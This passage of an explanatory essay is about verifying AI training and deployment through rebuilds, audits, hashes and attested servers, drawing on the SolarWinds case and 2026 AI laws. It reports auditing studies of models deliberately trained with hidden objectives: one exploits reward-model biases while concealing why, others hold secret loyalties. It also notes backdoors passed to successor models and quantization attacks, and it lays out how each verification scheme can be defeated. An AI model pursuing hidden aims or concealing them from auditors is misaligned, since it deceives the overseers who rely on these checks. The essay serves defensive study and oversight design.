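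Davidson and colleagues also point out that a disloyal model could pass its loyalty on to successors it helped develop. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. That figure is not evidence of hidden loyalties. People can read this code, unlike the output of Thompson's compiler, but reviewers have much more to read than before, and many may let an AI system do part of the reading. If the same model writes and reviews a change, the review is not independent. An unrelated model would be a better reviewer, for the same reason that Wheeler's method needs an independent compiler.

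### Auditing games and access to the training data

If a malicious input is approved, auditors may still find the problem in the finished model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first gave a model invented articles claiming that reward models, which score answers during training, give higher scores to certain features, such as chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to seek high scores from these reward models as a hidden aim. The trained model added chocolate to recipes even where it didn't belong, and avoided admitting why.

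Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three that had its weights and training data all discovered it, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The game was small, and because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The data was certainly valuable, though, because the invented articles described the preferences in plain language and a team with a suspicion could search the data for confirmation.

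Later games have focused on tools for examining the model itself. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country, and lets an AI agent investigate them. The agent found behaviours more easily when developers had implanted them by training the models on invented documents rather than on examples of the behaviour. The 2025 teams may therefore have had a relatively easy task.

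Searching training data for an aim works best when someone has written that aim in the data. A team that searched the owl-loving teacher model's lists for "owl" would have found only numbers. To find the cause, the team would have needed the teacher's instructions, which a developer can keep on record but does not have to release with the dataset.

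## Who can check a product whose source is secret

Records of how a developer made its training data help only the people who are allowed to read them. Anyone can download the source of a Debian package and rebuild it, but nobody outside SolarWinds could do that for Orion. The leading AI developers publish neither their training data nor their training code. Some release their weights, which lets outsiders repeat a quantization but not the training that produced the weights. Most of the process can be checked only by a company's own staff, outsiders it lets in, and authorities that can demand access.

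### How SolarWinds now builds its software twice

Krebs on Security reported that, after the attack, Ramakrishna said he was concerned that other companies had build processes like the one the attackers had exploited. SolarWinds' *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* (2022) describes how the company changed its own build process. The first change came with an Orion release on 25 January 2021, about six weeks after FireEye's warning. SolarWinds began tracing its compiled files to the hashes of their source files and comparing those hashes with version control. This would have exposed the altered InventoryManager.cs, as long as the hashes did not come from a server the attackers controlled.

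The system that followed shipped its first products later in 2021. It works like this:

1. Automatic security checks examine each change before it enters the main source code. Developers can't switch these checks off.
2. A standard environment, which engineers use every day, builds the program on temporary machines and destroys them after each task. It signs a record of every step.
3. A validation environment receives the same job as a message and repeats the build. It has no internet connection, and almost nobody has access to it.
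4. Both environments send their signed records to one database, which shows whether a given version of the source produced the same artifacts in both.

SolarWinds has also described this as three isolated build environments. In the white paper, though, the third one checks source code and doesn't build anything, so the comparison is between two builds.

SUNSPOT would have been much harder to use here, because the temporary machines don't last long enough for it to wait for a build. If the attackers had found another way to alter the standard build, the validation environment would still have compiled the clean source, and the results would have differed. To avoid this mismatch, they would have had to break into both environments in the same way.

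The design also guards against insiders. SolarWinds rejected two commercial build services, CircleCI and GitHub Actions, because developers define every step of those builds in files stored with the source code. Any of the company's more than 500 engineers could then have removed a security check from their own project. Under what SolarWinds calls its golden rule, developers decide what to build but do not control how the company validates it.

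Several attacks would still produce a match. Both environments take their source from the same repository, so a malicious change that a reviewer had approved would appear in both builds. They also run the same build software, which SolarWinds chose partly because it is easy to install in several identical copies, and a backdoor in that software could affect both. The company keeps third-party components in an internal store and scans them, but a bad component that passed the scan would enter both builds. An administrator who controlled both environments could defeat the comparison alone. The white paper shows the environments in separate cloud accounts and describes limits on who can use the validation environment, but it does not state whether different people administer the two or hold their signing keys.

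The installers are another weak point. SolarWinds delivers its Database Performance Analyzer as a Windows installer, a file type it could not build deterministically, so it compares the Java components inside instead. The company argues that this is enough because those components contain all the code that runs. That is true of the finished program, but a Windows installer can also run its own commands during installation, and an attacker could add some. Someone would also have to compare the rest of the installer, or at least explain every difference in it.

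Customers see none of these comparisons. They have better reason to trust SolarWinds than they did in 2020, but they still have to take the company's word that the two builds matched.

### Repeatable builds inside other companies

Few companies had been doing this voluntarily. Butler, Gamalielsson and colleagues (2022) interviewed developers and managers for *On Business Adoption and Use of Reproducible Builds for Open and Closed Source Software*. They found that businesses use reproducible builds for safety-critical and security products, and value them for tracing a product back to its source and for working with partners. But the interviewees saw reproducible builds mainly as good engineering and a badge of quality, with no tangible value to justify the expense. SolarWinds fits this pattern, since it started building twice only after an attack had shown the risk of building once.

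Inspectors who can read secret source code but can't rebuild the product may not be able to tell whether the two match, as Britain found with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Since 2010 Huawei has paid for a British centre where security-cleared staff examine its code. In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that it could not be confident that the code the staff had read was exactly the code Huawei had compiled for equipment in British networks. The inspectors might have been reviewing a clean repository while the networks ran something else. SolarWinds' engineers may also have been reviewing a clean repository when the Justice Department asked them about Orion.

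Builds can be verified even for very large commercial products. In *An Experience Report on Producing Verifiable Builds for Large-Scale Commercial Systems* (2021), Shi, Wen and colleagues worked on three Huawei systems. The main obstacles were strict security rules, complicated third-party components and the number of code changes. Fixing sources of variation one at a time, as Debian's contributors do, was too slow. The researchers combined such fixes with tighter control of the build environment and a tool for explaining the remaining differences, which raised the share of verified artifacts from under half to 100 percent. This standard is weaker than requiring identical files, because files also counted as verified if their differences could be explained with the tool.

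Where the source is public, companies already sell independent rebuilding as a service. Google and Oracle compile popular Java packages themselves with tighter security and distribute their own copies. Dietrich and Hassanshahi used a dataset that compares 265,690 compiled classes from the original developers' packages with the companies' versions, and about 13 percent were not bit-for-bit identical. The service is still useful to a customer who trusts Google's build more than one from an unknown volunteer's laptop. Google couldn't offer the same service for Orion unless SolarWinds gave it the source code.

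### A second team inside the laboratory

An AI developer could copy SolarWinds' arrangement by giving a second team its own machines, administrators and signing key, and releasing a model only after both teams have signed it.

The second team shouldn't read the training data from the first team's storage. If an intruder has swapped a file there, both teams will train on the swapped version and their results will match. The second team therefore has to copy the data when reviewers approve it, or at least record its hashes then and check the files against them later.

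Most of the steps after training take so little computing that the team can repeat them in full. It can redo the merging and quantization, rebuild the inference engine, and check the system prompt given to the live model against the approved text. Fine-tuning on fixed examples usually takes a small share of the computing, so the team can often repeat that too.

Pretraining costs far more. Suppose a run takes 90 days and $100 million of computing. Repeating all of it would double that cost, and few developers would spend that much on a check. Replaying 1 percent would take the whole cluster about 22 hours and cost about $1 million. The original run also has to be deterministic, which would add about $2 million at the 2 percent slowdown reported for Megatron Core.

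An internal team can use this low-overhead determinism because it has access to the same type of cluster as the first team. An outsider with different chips would need arithmetic that gives bit-identical results on both sets of chips, which has so far slowed training by at least 12 percent. In either case, replaying 1 percent of the training steps would almost certainly miss a single altered step.

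This arrangement keeps secrets inside the company and protects well against an outside intruder or a single dishonest employee. It does little against the company's leadership, because an executive who can dismiss the heads of both teams can order both to sign.

### An outside auditor on the premises

An outside auditor could do the same work inside the company's buildings, so the data and weights wouldn't have to leave. But the company supplies everything the auditor looks at. It could hand over a clean dataset that it never used, or lend the auditor a machine rigged to report whatever the company wants.

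The order of the steps can prevent some of this:

1. The developer publishes a hash covering the data, code, settings and checkpoints before it knows what the auditor will ask for.
2. The auditor picks parts of the run at random.
3. The developer opens the records for those parts, and the auditor checks that they fit the published hash.
4. The auditor installs software of its own on the machines for the replay and compares the results with the recorded weights.
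5. The auditor publishes the outcome and the hash of the weights it checked, but none of the data.

The computing costs about as much as it does for an internal team, and the auditor's fees are extra. The cluster also can't train anything else while the auditor is using it. The company has to reveal its most valuable secrets to a few outsiders, who may later work for a competitor. An auditor who can read the weights could also steal them. Searching the auditors and keeping their equipment on site reduces that risk, but the company could then tamper with the equipment.

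An auditor who depends on the company for next year's fee has a reason to overlook problems, and hashes can't prevent that. Having a regulator choose the auditor would help, as would requiring the company to give public reasons for dismissing one. A second auditor would also help, but only if it didn't use the same software and list of questions as the first.

### Hashes published now and opened later

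A developer that won't let anyone in today can still publish hashes of its records. Plain hashes would give some secrets away. If a developer published the hash of every document in its dataset, anyone who suspected that a certain novel was there could hash the novel and look for it. So the developer adds a secret random number to each document before hashing it:

`published value = H(random number + document)`

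The developer can open one of these values later by revealing the document and its random number, which lets anyone repeat the calculation. The developer can also combine millions of these values into one hash with a Merkle tree, the structure that Sigstore's log uses, and then open a single document without revealing the others.

Hashing takes little compute even for the largest models, but the developer also has to keep the files, since a hash can't be checked against a file that has been deleted. A checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up roughly 14 terabytes, including the optimizer state. A hundred of them take up 1.4 petabytes, which costs about $340,000 a year to store at $20 per terabyte per month.

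This arrangement needs no outsider until something goes wrong. If a released model turns out to have a backdoor, investigators can ask for the records made during training and know that nobody has changed them since. The developer can still commit to false records without anyone's help, but it would have to invent them before knowing what investigators would ask. That makes a consistent lie harder, particularly if someone replays part of the training run. The developer could also refuse to disclose the records, so the arrangement needs a contract or law that forces disclosure.

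### Attested machines and the comparison of costs

Attested servers can also let users check whether they are getting the model that evaluators tested. The evaluator publishes the hash of the exact quantized weights it tested. A server's processor then reports the hash of the weights it has loaded, and the user's app compares the two. The weights stay secret because outsiders see only a hash.

But remote attestation was designed mostly to protect a customer from whoever runs the server, and here the developer may have the server in its own building, which makes physical attacks on the processor easier. Someone also has to read the attested software to confirm that it uses the weights it reports, and if that software is secret, an auditor has to do this.

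The amounts in the table are for the imaginary $100 million run with a trillion weights.

| Arrangement | Main cost | Who learns the secrets | Who could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second internal team | About $3 million for a 1% replay, plus staff | Nobody outside the company | Managers in charge of both teams |
| Outside auditor on the premises | About the same, plus fees and the disruption | The auditor's staff | The company together with its auditor |
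| Hashes opened later | About $340,000 a year for storage | Nobody at first, then whoever may demand the records | The company alone, if its records are false from the start |
| Attested machines | Protected hardware and changes to the software | Nobody, apart from whoever reviews the software | The chip maker, or company staff with physical access |

Recording the hashes is the obvious first step, because it takes little effort and an auditor needs them. They also can't be added afterwards, so a developer that starts recording them next year will have no reliable record of a model it trained this year.

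### What developers have promised and laws require

None of the main commitments in force or announced by December 2026 explicitly requires anyone to confirm that a model's weights were produced from the approved inputs, or that the model being served is the one that was evaluated. But some give an outsider enough access to check.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company are well placed to hash the weights they test and compare the result with a hash of the weights on live servers. But they would need access to those servers, and their job is usually to find out what a model can do, which is a different task.

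The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in making developers disclose how they make their models. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document the training process and the origin of the data, and to give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model and its source code. An expert with that access could replay part of a training run if the developer had kept the necessary records. The Act does not require developers to make training repeatable, so an expert might find that the documents describe an approved dataset but do not show that the training run used it.

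Illinois has passed the first American law that requires large AI developers to undergo outside audits. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law covers all developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its most demanding duties, including the audit, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither California nor New York requires an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

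Each year an independent auditor will assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. This is a sensible way to handle secrets, because officials can learn more than the public.

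The final text of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires developers to have a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification by insiders or outsiders. An auditor could reasonably ask to see hashes and access records under this provision. It is less clear that this part of the law covers poisoned data, which changes the weights through a training run the developer authorized. Because the provision concerns unreleased weights, it may not help with a swap on the live servers.

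The law only indirectly addresses whether a deployed model matches the one that was tested. Before deploying a substantially modified version of a model, a large developer has to publish a summary of its risk assessments. But each developer sets out in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. A company might decide that quantization isn't, although Egashira and colleagues showed with their attacks that it can turn a well-behaved model into a harmful one.

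The duty to report incidents is even narrower. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* classifies unauthorized modification of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a backdoor in its weights before anyone was hurt would not have to report it under that definition, although another might apply, such as the one for harm from a catastrophic risk. An attack like SUNBURST, which gave spies access to government networks, would probably not have met the injury test. The law does help employees who notice something wrong. Davis Wright Tremaine describes an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates for the person who made the report and quarterly summaries for the company's directors. This makes collusion riskier because a single unwilling participant can reveal it.

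Cooley warns developers that the audit findings could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, and suggests reviewing the role of legal privilege. A company that follows this advice has a reason to keep the audit close to the minimum, because a voluntary replay of its training might uncover a problem that it would then have to explain in court.

The White House accord, which Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, takes effect sooner but requires less. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers of oversight. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal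 team check that the monitoring works, have an external auditor or evaluator assess it independently, and report to an independent committee of the board.

These layers mainly address dangerous behaviour by models, such as hacking into other systems. None mentions the origin of the weights or a comparison between the tested and served versions. An auditor could argue that monitoring isn't working as intended if it checks the wrong model, and ask for hashes on that basis. But the accord doesn't prescribe a method, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't set up a common auditor either.

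On 3 December the companies met administration officials and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company will form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they aim to have held the first board committee review. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need for standards for auditing these controls. Those standards could still require companies to hash the approved inputs and the served weights, but the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the minimum controls that the auditors will examine.
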